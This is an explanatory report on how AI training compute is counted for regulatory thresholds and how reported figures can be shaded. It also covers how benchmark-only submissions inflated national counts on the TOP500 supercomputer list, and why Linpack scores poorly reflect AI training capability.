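# Designing AI compute reporting thresholds that resist gaming

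## How computing power is counted and why reported figures mislead

Computing power, or "compute", is the arithmetic that chips perform to build and run AI models. Governments now write quantities of it into law. A developer that trains a model with more than a set amount must notify a regulator, and an exporter needs a licence for chips above a set speed. Ministries also compare how much capacity their countries have. Compute suits these purposes because people can, in principle, count it, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But counting it involves choices, and the organisations that have to report make most of them.

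### Work and speed

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Work done is measured in total FLOP, while speed, which a chip has whether or not anyone is using it, is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed. Rules about AI models use totals because a training run (the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers) is a finite amount of work, while rules about chips and data centres use speeds.

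Even the definition of a single operation took time to settle. Numerical analysts once counted a multiplication and the addition that followed it as one operation, and counting them as two became standard only around 1989. Harder arithmetic needs its own convention. Netlib's *Terms*, an old lecture slide, counts a division or a square root as four operations and a logarithm as eight. The convention for harder arithmetic hardly matters for AI, since almost all the work consists of multiplying and adding numbers in large grids called matrices.

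### One chip, many speeds

Peak performance is the speed a chip could reach in theory. Anyone can calculate it from the design of the Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick for other AI chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the H100's 132 processing blocks by the 4,096 operations each can perform per clock tick on 16-bit numbers, then by 1.83 billion ticks per second, to get 989 trillion FLOP/s.

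The result of that sum depends heavily on the 16-bit precision. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, and halving it typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. Developers choose lower precision for its speed because neural networks tolerate coarse numbers well. At an equal total of FLOP, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

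Quoted speeds can also assume sparsity. In networks where two of every four stored values are zero, the H100 can skip the multiplications that involve the zeros. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the quoted speed. When Nvidia introduced the design, it listed the speeds without skipping (dense) and with skipping (sparse) side by side, and labelled the sparse one "effective". Its current specification table gives only the sparse figures for the AI formats, with an asterisk. The often-quoted figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s can therefore mean 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity or 8-bit arithmetic without it. Across the whole table, the H100's listed speeds range from 34 trillion FLOP/s (64-bit, on its standard units) to 3,958 trillion (8-bit, sparse), a factor of about 116.

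Nvidia's launch material also described a block of 256 H100s as "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute", which means 10¹⁸ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, including operations on zeros that the chip skips. The same block reaches about a quarter of that rate in dense 16-bit computation and less than 2% at 64 bits, the precision that supercomputer rankings traditionally use.

### What a real job achieves

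No real job runs at peak performance for long, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a job achieves. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60%. Nvidia researchers found values near the bottom of that range. Pedersen and colleagues report that utilisation averaged about 20% in a two-week review of a collection of large internal clusters, and 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s at a commercial cluster.

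Those averages may be unreliable because utilisation is usually calculated from the model's design. The training software works out how many operations the design should require, then divides by the time taken and the chips' peak speed. In one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation, while counters on the chips showed 26%. The software's formula treated parts of the model as handling data at full width, when the model first squeezed the data to a quarter of that width, so it overstated the operations roughly threefold. This was a bug, and nobody seems to have had a motive for it, but in a regulatory filing it would have inflated the reported total, and a regulator could not have detected it from the filing alone.

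A utilisation percentage also means little without the peak speed it is measured against. During a month-long run on 6,144 newer Nvidia chips, the engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only. The chips did about as much work per second as before, but stated utilisation rose because the same work was a larger share of the lower 16-bit peak.

### A worked example

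Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s that trains a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The usual estimate multiplies four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. With the dense 16-bit peak, the total is 10,000 × 989 trillion × 7.776 million × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table changes only the peak figure.

| Peak figure put into the formula | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Resulting total, in FLOP |
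|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, standard units | 34 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 64-bit, matrix units | 67 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit dense, or 16-bit sparse | 1,979 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

At most one of these rows describes any given run. If the developer trained in dense 16-bit arithmetic, then 40% of the 16-bit peak is the same rate of work as 20% of the dense 8-bit peak and 10% of the sparse one, and the total stays at 3.1 × 10²⁵ as long as the percentage and the peak match. The error comes from mixing them. (If the chips really did run 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the 8-bit peak, they did twice the work, and the larger total is right.)

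The EU's legal threshold for the most capable models is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is 10²⁶. Using the sparse figure would put this run over California's threshold, although the actual computation is far below it. Changing the utilisation figure affects the total less. The total is 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 20% and 4.6 × 10²⁵ at 60%, and the developer would have to state less than 13% to get below the EU's threshold, which should arouse suspicion. When a run is closer to a threshold, a small difference in utilisation can determine which side it falls on. A cluster of 4,000 chips running for the same 90 days produces 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation and 0.92 × 10²⁵ at 30%, and both percentages are ordinary.

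Outsiders often have to guess these inputs. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. To estimate some Chinese developers' training costs, Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35%, and used the dense 16-bit peak unless the developer had specifically stated that it trained in 8-bit. These are sensible defaults, but the utilisation range alone lets the estimate vary by more than a factor of two.

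Fleets that mix different chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, using 16-bit performance for chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. This method standardizes the precision and excludes sparsity, but it still measures peak performance, and chips' usefulness can grow faster than their peak performance. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

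### Why anyone would shade the figure

A reporting threshold is a figure above which a developer, operator or exporter must notify, document or seek a licence. In AI law, it serves as an inexpensive first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. They don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs, because that requires examining the model. A national compute tally, by contrast, estimates how much capacity a country hosts, owns or uses, so that officials can compare countries or judge what a subsidy or an export ban has achieved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for instance, charts each country's share of the performance of AI supercomputers. The totals for hosting, owning and using can differ, since a data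 centre in one country may belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third.

The figure an organization prefers to report depends on who is asking. A laboratory or ministry that wants prestige or subsidy has reason to look large, while a developer facing regulation or a chip maker facing export controls has reason to look small. One company can be in both positions at once. For the 10,000-chip cluster above, a press release could give a speed of 39.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, using the sparse 8-bit peak, while a filing could give about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, using the rate achieved on its 16-bit job. Both figures are accurate, although they differ by a factor of ten.

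Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, identify several distinct mechanisms for this. McIntyre (2000) records that the explanation in Goodhart's own field was that financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies the law to compute thresholds and predicts that some harmful systems will fall below the threshold, while some large computations unrelated to weapons will exceed it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, objected that the EU's threshold rewards developers for getting under it, whether or not their models become less dangerous.

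### Four ways a figure goes wrong

The easiest way for a developer to change a reported compute figure is to choose which stages of training to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, partly because later adjustment of the model, called fine-tuning, usually took around 1% as much compute. That was reasonable at the time, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* later reported that compute for one of the later stages, which trains models to reason through problems, had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A rule that counts only the main run would then miss more than half of the compute used in training.

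When the reported figure is a measured score, a machine's owner can tune for the test. The H100 multiplies matrices in tiles of fixed size and fills any partly empty tile with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding adds 2% to 3% more arithmetic on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions, and sometimes more than 50% for small ones. Whoever chooses the matrix dimensions therefore has a good deal of influence over the score. An owner can report an excellent, genuine result on one huge problem with convenient dimensions, such as the one used to rank supercomputers on the TOP500 list, but users with less regular problems will never reach that speed.

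Splitting or merging the models, chips or clusters being counted can change the reported figure. A developer might divide one training run into smaller jobs at several cloud companies, so that no single company sees a large one; *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring". Merging models can also lower the figure. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one. The sum is 10²⁶, but Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, arguing that joining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They concede that this could let a developer hide FLOP by surrounding one large model with slightly smaller ones. They saw no evidence that anyone was doing this, and would switch to the sum if someone did. In a ranking of machines, owners instead want a larger figure, which they can get by presenting several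 clusters as one.

Finally, an organisation may not report at all. Erben and colleagues describe publishing a model's training compute as unusual among developers. These gaps probably distort a tally more than random omissions would, because organisations with the most to lose from disclosure have the most reason to withhold their figures. Some organisations, though, don't report because they lack the data. When Nvidia's researchers began their review, only about a fifth of the work on the company's own fleet had any utilisation measurement.

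### Honest efficiency gains

A low figure may also be accurate. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary technical progress, distinct from circumvention. A better training method reduces the number of operations the chips perform, whereas redefining the last stage of training as something else, dividing the job among four cloud companies, or declining to report it leaves that number unchanged.

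A developer that raises utilisation from 30% to 45%, or moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, finishes sooner and pays less, but the model still needs about the same number of operations. The improvement would lower a total measured in chip-hours or dollars but not one measured in FLOP, which is an advantage of setting thresholds in FLOP.

Compute figures are harder to interpret for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model's training run does use little compute, but the large model's training contributed to the small one's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore treat this kind of reuse as a possible loophole and propose that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. The low figure is misleading if nobody reports the large model's compute.

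The trade-off between training a model and running it is even harder to address. The same authors estimate that letting a model use 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than usual on each answer can make up for about 100 times less in training. A developer who does this hides nothing, and an auditor with access to every training chip would confirm the reported figure, but the model would be just as capable as one well above the reporting threshold.

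## How benchmark-only submissions filled the TOP500 list

The TOP500 is a ranking of supercomputers that journalists often read as a league table of nations. According to TOP500, the list began in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany and was repeated that November out of curiosity. It has come out every June and November since. Taking part is voluntary, so the list shows the 500 best scores that owners and vendors chose to submit. In the late 2010s, they submitted many scores from machines that normally ran websites and telecom networks.

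### What a submitter has to provide

A machine's score comes from Linpack, which times the solution of a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The entry score is whatever the 500th machine achieved, not a fixed minimum, so it rises as faster machines arrive. It was 0.153 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in November 2014, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2014). It was 1.14 petaflop/s by November 2019 and reached 2.857 in November 2026.

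In their call for participation, the TOP500 organisers ask for the manufacturer, the model, the customer's full name, the location, the year of installation, the processors, the memory and the field of application, for which "benchmarking" is one of the suggested answers. The score goes to Jack Dongarra, one of the list's authors. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone adding a result should send him the program's output, with the compiler, the optimisation settings and the site. The organisers cross-check entries against other sources and examine a random sample more closely. For the sampled entries, they ask the supplier to put them in touch with the site, so a vendor who wanted to mislead them would also supply the contact used to check its entry.

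A score estimated from a machine's specification shouldn't qualify, because the organisers define a Linpack score as performance achieved in a run and theoretical peak as a paper calculation. Neither the call nor the FAQ has a rule on copying a score from an identical machine. HPC Challenge, a related set of tests that includes Linpack, requires a separate run on every computer, even if another has identical processors and an identical network.

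Some submitters probably copied results from one system to another. TOP500's *Shoubu Supercomputer in Japan Repeats as the Most Energy-Efficient on Green500 List* (2015) includes two clusters from the Chinese vendor Inspur in the November 2015 Green500, which ranks systems by energy efficiency. Both clusters have the customer name "Internet Service" and a result of 3,775.5 million operations per second per watt. Two separate measurements would rarely agree to five digits. According to the organisers' FAQ, system load, compiler versions and many other factors can change a result even when the processors are the same.

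The organisers also exclude any system assembled only to run Linpack and get onto the list, and they expect systems to stay available "for an extended period of time". A vendor's own sites may hold at most 5% of that vendor's total listed performance. A vendor can still ask its customers to run the test. A web company's cluster exists to serve web pages, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, and it only has to be *able* to solve scientific problems. The vendor cap doesn't apply either, because the cluster is at a customer's site.

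### Sugon's customers run a test

In mid-2015 Sugon, a Chinese server maker, had five machines on the list, all at major research centres. By November it had about 50. The Next Platform, a trade publication on large-scale computing, found that most of the new machines were clustered near the bottom of the list and had very similar designs. Almost all belonged to telecom and internet companies. In its view, Sugon had persuaded web companies to run Linpack because it wanted recognition in a home market that IBM, Dell and HP had dominated. Dongarra also pointed to Sugon when explaining China's rise, in an email quoted in China Daily's *Tianhe-2 retains world's most powerful supercomputer* (2015): "The large number of submissions came from Sugon."

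In the same few months, Inspur went from one system to 15 and Lenovo from three to 25, although some of Lenovo's growth was relabelling because it had just bought IBM's server business. Together the three vendors gained about 80 systems, more than the total increase in China's count, from 37 to 109.

| Edition | US systems | Chinese systems | Systems by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 233 | 37 | Sugon 5, Lenovo 3, Inspur 1 |
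| November 2015 | 199 | 109 | Sugon 49, Lenovo 25, Inspur 15 |
| November 2017 | 143 | 202 | HPE 123, Lenovo 81, Inspur 56 |
| June 2018 | 124 | 206 | Lenovo 119 |
| November 2019 | 118 | 227 | Lenovo 174, Sugon 71, Inspur 65, HPE 35 |

The 2015 country counts come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2015). Press coverage at the time gave the US 201 systems instead of 199, and similar small discrepancies recur in later years.

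The networks changed along with the vendors. Processors in a scientific simulation exchange data constantly, so research centres usually pay for a fast specialised network such as InfiniBand, while web servers work well with ordinary Ethernet. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) counted 257 InfiniBand systems and 147 Ethernet systems in June 2015. By November 2019, there were 140 InfiniBand systems and 258 Ethernet systems. A rival fast network from Intel replaced some of the InfiniBand systems, but that doesn't explain the gain in Ethernet.

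The best estimate of how many listed machines were not doing traditional high-performance computing (scientific and engineering simulation) comes from Gilad Shainer, a marketing executive at the network company Mellanox. Shainer's classification of the June 2018 list, published by The Next Platform, counted 253 machines that did this work and 247 that did something else. Mellanox sold the adapters inside all 76 machines with the faster kinds of Ethernet, and by its account only one of those ran simulations. Most of the others were parts of cloud and web data centres. Mellanox also led the market for InfiniBand, so Shainer had a commercial reason to show that "real" supercomputers use it. But Mellanox knew who its customers were, and even if it misclassified a good many of the 76 machines, most of them would still not have been running simulations.

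Without the 247 benchmark-only entries, China's count fell from 206 to 29 and the US count from 124 to 85. China therefore had 177 of these entries, the US had 39 and other countries had 31. The practice was concentrated in China, but more than a quarter of the entries were from elsewhere.

The practice began before the Chinese surge and has outlasted it. An earlier TOP500 edition, in which 23 teraflop/s (0.023 petaflop/s) was enough for about 400th place, lists an American "IT Service Provider (B)" on gigabit Ethernet and two IBM clusters under "Telecommunications", Italy, with identical core counts, scores and power draw. Entries like these came mostly from IBM and Hewlett-Packard before the Chinese vendors took up the practice. In November 2025, TOP500 (2025) listed four consecutive Lenovo clusters belonging to an unnamed "Software Company" in the United States, each with 84,096 cores,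 100-gigabit Ethernet and a score of 3.13 petaflop/s. In June 2026, TOP500 (2026) listed three more under the same label, each with a score of 3.64 petaflop/s.

### The case for and against the entries

Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform has been the most persistent critic. When China overtook the US in November 2017, Morgan wrote in The Next Platform that many of the machines had little to do with scientific computing and had pushed real scientific systems off the bottom. He called it ridiculous to suppose that the US had less computing power than China. By his estimate Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon could cut their fleets into clusters of 15,000 servers, score about 15 petaflop/s with each, and fill every place on the list below sixth, with about 40 clusters to spare. (He also put the four companies' total at 2,500 exaflop/s or more, which is hundreds of times what those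 clusters add up to, and must be a slip.)

Liu Jun, who ran the supercomputing business of the Chinese vendor Inspur, partly agreed. Inspur had just gone from 20 systems on the list to 56 in six months. Liu credited China's investment in the field but cautioned that overtaking the United States meant little while American companies still controlled the main processors, according to Xinhua's *China dominates list of world's top supercomputers again* (2017).

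One reasonable defence of these submissions is that the machines existed and the scores were real. Nobody seems to have accused the companies of making up results, and the figures look like honest measurements on slow networks. The four American clusters from 2025 reached 45% of their theoretical peak, compared with an average of 63% for the whole list in June 2021. Web companies' clusters are also large computers, and Morgan acknowledges in The Next Platform that the organisers want results from as many machines and designs as possible to compare. A reader commenting on a later article by Morgan objected that the best machine-learning research was already happening on the big web companies' clusters and that the TOP500 was no longer the definitive ranking of fast computers.

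The defence works for individual entries. It is much weaker for the national counts that newspapers took from the list, because those counts depended on how many owners a vendor had persuaded to run the benchmark.

### System share and performance share

In the November 2019 edition, China had nearly twice as many systems as the US but a smaller share of the total performance. The first two rows below come from TOP500's announcement. The next two come from HPCwire (2019), which analysed the top 100 separately to filter out the web companies' machines. The remaining rows are calculated by subtraction.

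| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the list | 118 (23.6%) | 227 (45.4%) |
| Share of total performance | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| Systems in the top 100 | 39 | 9 |
| Share of top-100 performance | 49.7% | 17.5% |
| Systems ranked 101 to 500 | 79 | 218 |
| Average score of those, petaflop/s | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Outside the top 100, Chinese and American machines were the same size on average, but China had nearly three times as many. These lower-ranked systems supplied two thirds of China's total performance and a fifth of America's. In the top 100, two machines, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, provided 154 of China's 176 petaflop/s.

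So performance share is the better of the two measures, but it corrects only for split clusters. Dividing a cluster into ten entries multiplies the system count by ten but barely changes the total score. Admitting a web company's cluster to the list raises both, which is why China's share of performance drops from 31.9% to 17.5% when HPCwire removes the lower 400 machines. That cut is crude, because it also removes hundreds of smaller machines, many of them at real research centres. It also can't account for systems that owners didn't submit, and HPCwire reported that China had withheld one or possibly two very large systems for political reasons.

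### Twenty petaflop/s as one system or seventeen

Suppose a company owned identical servers whose Linpack scores totaled 20 petaflop/s. Submitted as a single system in November 2019, they would have ranked in the top ten, just ahead of Japan's ABCI at 19.9. The company could instead have split them into smaller systems and submitted each one separately, as long as each met the list's minimum score.

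| Edition | Entry score, petaflop/s | Most entries from 20 petaflop/s | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 0.548 | 36 | 0.556 |
| June 2018 | 0.716 | 27 | 0.741 |
| November 2019 | 1.14 | 17 | 1.18 |
| November 2026 | 2.857 | 7 | 2.857 |

With 17 entries instead of one, the company would have held 3.4% of the places in November 2019 rather than 0.2%, and pushed 16 more machines off the bottom of the list. Its share of total performance would have been about 1.2% either way. China's count grew by eight systems between the June and November editions that year, so how one company filed its entries could have produced or cancelled the announcement's leading trend.

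Dividing the servers also has a technical advantage. On plain Ethernet, the network limits Linpack performance more as the number of servers grows, and a single run across all of them would probably score below 20. Separate runs are easier to get right. If the organisers accept copied scores, the company needs to take only one slice out of service and can report the result 17 times.

In practice the company would make fewer and larger slices, because it can't know the next entry score in advance and systems near the bottom soon fall off the list. The machine in last place in November 2017 had been 370th that June. Real submitters seem to have left a margin. The November 2021 list included four nearly identical Lenovo clusters for "Service Provider T" in China, at 2.68 to 2.72 petaflop/s, well above the 1.52 that had been enough for entry that June (TOP500, 2021). At least two of them were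 still listed three years later, around 400th place (TOP500, 2024).

Outsiders cannot tell whether Service Provider T's clusters were one installation or several. The organisers collect the customer's full name, but the published list often gives only a label such as "Internet Service" or "Software Company". The seven American entries from 2025 and 2026 total 23.4 petaflop/s, close to the total for the made-up company here. They may belong to one owner in one building, or to several.

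### What the organisers left alone

Morgan argued in 2018 that owners should have to show that a machine does high-performance computing before it can enter the list. In June 2021 he complained again, in The Next Platform, about telecom and service-provider clusters in the US, China and Europe that their owners had carved up "to game the list for nationalistic purposes". By then, anyone could also rent a large cloud system for a few hours, run Linpack and submit the score. He proposed either admitting a cloud system only if at least a quarter of its capacity was active for half the year, or giving cloud systems their own list.

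The organisers have adopted none of this in the current call for participation. They require systems to be persistent but don't specify for how many months, and they ask for the field of application but not for proof of it. They do reserve the right to verify any score and to remove any entry without giving a reason. Their ban on Linpack-only systems hasn't removed the identical "Software Company" clusters.

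The TOP500 organisers may have been right to avoid a test of purpose. Someone would have to decide what counts as high-performance computing, even for owners who don't want their names published, and the boundary has become hard to draw. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists Eagle, part of Microsoft's cloud, as the seventh-fastest machine. A rule against splitting one system into several entries would be easier to apply. The organisers could limit each owner to one entry per site, require a separate run for each entry, and publish the owner's name. The first of these rules alone would have combined the 17 systems in the example into one entry.

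### Twenty-seven new systems

The November 2026 edition has only 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the list. TOP500 (2026) calls this the lowest number on record "by a wide margin". There were 45 a year earlier, and probably about 130 in November 2017, when the machine ranked 370th fell to 500th. Telecom and web clusters accounted for part of that earlier turnover. Morgan pointed out at the time that these clusters were keeping the list's total performance closer to its historical trend, so the benchmark-only entries probably also hid a slowdown in ordinary supercomputing for some years.

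Growth in computing as a whole has not slowed. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the combined score of all 500 systems rose 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI chips equal more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At the H100's 64-bit matrix peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s, the whole TOP500 equals about 292,000 H100s, or 2% of that total. The comparison is rough, since H100-equivalents measure low-precision speed and the list measures 64-bit speed, but no plausible correction would close the gap. 翁 also reports that the list's organisers think growth has moved to "AI factories".

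The owners of those AI clusters could enter the list. In June 2023 a buyer needed fewer than ten of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers to qualify, yet only four H100 systems were listed, according to ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023). Some supercomputing centres also stay off the list, including China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, according to The Next Platform (2025). It notes that such sites may still run Linpack to check that a new machine works, without submitting the result. Owners submit to a voluntary list when they expect to gain from being on it. In 2015 Sugon wanted the publicity from having its customers' machines listed, whereas a company with 100,000 AI chips has little to gain from any place on the list, even first.

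China's count has fallen sharply because its institutions largely stopped submitting. It went from 30 systems in June 2026 to 18 in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), even though the top-ranked machine is Chinese. The US count rose from 162 to 163. Much of the Chinese drop may be due to the entry score, which rose from 2.662 to 2.857 petaflop/s between the two editions. All four of Service Provider T's clusters had scored between those figures.

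## Why a Linpack score says little about AI work

The Linpack score of LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the TOP500 since June 2026, is a poor guide to how fast it could train an AI model. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers avoid, and leaves out much of what slows a training run. LineShine belongs to the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen and does real scientific work. 翁 reports that researchers have run 22 applications on the entire machine, so the objection to benchmark-only entries doesn't apply to it.

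### Inside a Linpack run

Linpack solves a system of linear equations, such as 3x + 2y = 12 and x + y = 5, but with millions of unknowns. The system is dense, meaning every unknown appears in every equation, so n equations need a table of n × n coefficients (a matrix). The program fills the matrix with random 64-bit numbers and spreads it over all the processors. It then eliminates one unknown after another by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others, until the last equation has only one left. It solves that equation, works backwards to find the other unknowns, and puts the solution into the original equations to check that the error is small.

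The organisers require ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for Linpack. In *SC'25 recap*, an engineer's account of the field's main conference, Lockwood (2025) objects to their ban on the Ozaki scheme, which uses low-precision arithmetic to get equally accurate answers much faster.

Elimination takes about ⅔n³ operations, and the other steps are negligible at this scale, so:

Linpack score ≈ ⅔n³ ÷ running time

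For LineShine, n was 37,647,359, according to the results file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), so the run required 3.56 × 10²² operations. It took 16,181 seconds, or four and a half hours, according to Lockwood. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is the published score. Anyone can repeat this check, but it wouldn't catch a false running time.

The formula also explains which hardware does well. There are ⅔n³ operations but only n² coefficients, so each coefficient takes part in about 25 million operations on average. A processor can copy a small block of the matrix into its on-chip memory and calculate with it for a long time before it needs the next block. A larger matrix lets the processor reuse each number more, so operators fill as much memory as they can. LineShine's matrix took up about 11.3 petabytes. Based on the description in *CerebroSim*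 (2026), its 22,680 servers have about 1.5 petabytes of fast memory and 11.6 of slower memory, so most of the matrix must have been in the slower memory. LineShine still reached 80% of its peak performance.

Linpack reuses data so heavily that its score depends far more on arithmetic units than on memory. Each of LineShine's LX2 processors has matrix-multiplication units with about four times the theoretical peak of its ordinary vector instructions, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026). Linpack can use those units for nearly all its work, but a program that can't arrange its work as matrix multiplication can reach at most about a quarter of the advertised peak. A slow network lowers a Linpack score, as it did for the web companies' Ethernet clusters, but it slows many simulations much more.

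### Two other tests

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG) solves a sparse system of equations, in which almost all the coefficients are zero. Physical simulations often produce such systems, because a point in a block of metal, for example, exchanges heat only with the points next to it. Each equation in HPCG involves at most 27 unknowns, which correspond to one point in a three-dimensional grid and its immediate neighbours. The program starts with a guess, multiplies the matrix of coefficients by that guess to measure its error, adds up the errors across the whole machine, improves the guess and repeats.

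For each of those multiplications, the processor must read the entire matrix from memory, and it uses each coefficient for only one multiplication and one addition. A coefficient takes 8 bytes, plus typically 4 to record its position, so the processor performs two operations for every 12 bytes it reads. The LX2 can read about 4 trillion bytes per second from its fast memory, which limits it to roughly 0.67 trillion FLOP/s, or 1% of its 64-bit peak of 60.3 trillion, however fast its arithmetic units are. LineShine's HPCG score works out to 0.49 trillion FLOP/s per processor, close to this rough estimate.

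HPL-MxP solves dense equations, as Linpack does, but allows lower precision for most of the arithmetic. The program first does the elimination at low precision, such as 16-bit, to get a rough solution quickly. It then puts that solution into the original equations at 64-bit precision, measures the error, and reuses the low-precision elimination to calculate a correction. After a few rounds of correction, the answer is as accurate as Linpack's. Each round takes only a small multiple of n² operations, so the low-precision elimination accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. The score is again about ⅔n³ divided by the running time, whatever precision the operator chose. AI training also consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices at low precision, so HPL-MxP uses the same parts of a chip.

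### LineShine on all three

In June 2026, LineShine came first on Linpack and HPCG but fourth on HPL-MxP, behind three American machines, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). In November it still led Linpack and HPCG, and Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) lists the same three American machines at the top of HPL-MxP. The table compares LineShine with El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, and Sunway TaihuLight, the last Chinese system to lead the list before it, in 2017.

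| | LineShine | El Capitan | Sunway TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack, petaflop/s | 2,198 | 1,809 | 93 |
| HPCG, petaflop/s | 22.00 | 17.41 | 0.48 |
| HPCG as a share of Linpack | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| HPL-MxP, petaflop/s | 7,920 | 16,700 | no result |
| HPL-MxP as a multiple of Linpack | 3.6 | 9.2 | no result |

LineShine and El Capitan both fall to about 1% of their Linpack speed when limited by memory speed. TaihuLight fell to about 0.5% because its designers had paired fast processors with slow memory. Japan's Fugaku does much better. Its Linpack score is only a fifth of LineShine's, but TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks it third with 16.00 petaflop/s, nearly three quarters of LineShine's HPCG score.

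The top two machines swap places on HPL-MxP, where El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine. TOP500 attributes LineShine's small gain from lower precision to its lack of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in other leading machines. US export controls restrict China's access to the best accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US El Capitan* suggests memory bandwidth, immature software and the network as further causes, but warns that it may be too early to draw firm conclusions.

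The processor's specification is probably enough to explain LineShine's result. Lockwood gives the LX2's 16-bit speed as 240 trillion FLOP/s, four times its 64-bit speed, so a 16-bit run could improve on Linpack by a factor of about four at most, and LineShine's improved by 3.6. LineShine also took fourth place very narrowly. TOP500 lists it at 7.9227 exaflop/s and Germany's JUPITER Booster at 7.9221, although JUPITER's Linpack score is less than half of LineShine's.

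Linpack can rank two machines in the opposite order from their peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic used to train AI. LineShine's 45,360 processors have a combined 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaflop/s, the same as about 11,000 H100s. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list with a quarter of LineShine's Linpack score, has 14,400 H100s, judging by its core count, so on paper it is faster for 16-bit training. LineShine would be ahead at 8 bits, but Dongarra (2026), a report on LineShine, lists only integer formats at that size, which developers use more for running models than for training them.

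Experts interviewed for Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) also said the result may reveal more about Beijing's wish to demonstrate self-sufficiency than about its position in the AI race. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said that if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". Addison Snell, head of the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, was less surprised by the machine's speed than by China's decision to submit it and seek recognition.

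LineShine can train AI models, but its lead on Linpack doesn't carry over to training. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes using it, with the standard AI software PyTorch, to train models that predict the forces between atoms. A scientific centre doing that kind of work may value having simulation and training on the same machine.

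### Blue Waters stays off the list

Supercomputer operators complained about Linpack well before the AI boom. In November 2012, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois was about to open Blue Waters, then the largest machine Cray had built. William Kramer, the project's deputy director, announced in *Top problems with the TOP500* (2012) that the project would not submit a Linpack score "this fall or any other time". The National Science Foundation, which funded the project, supported the decision.

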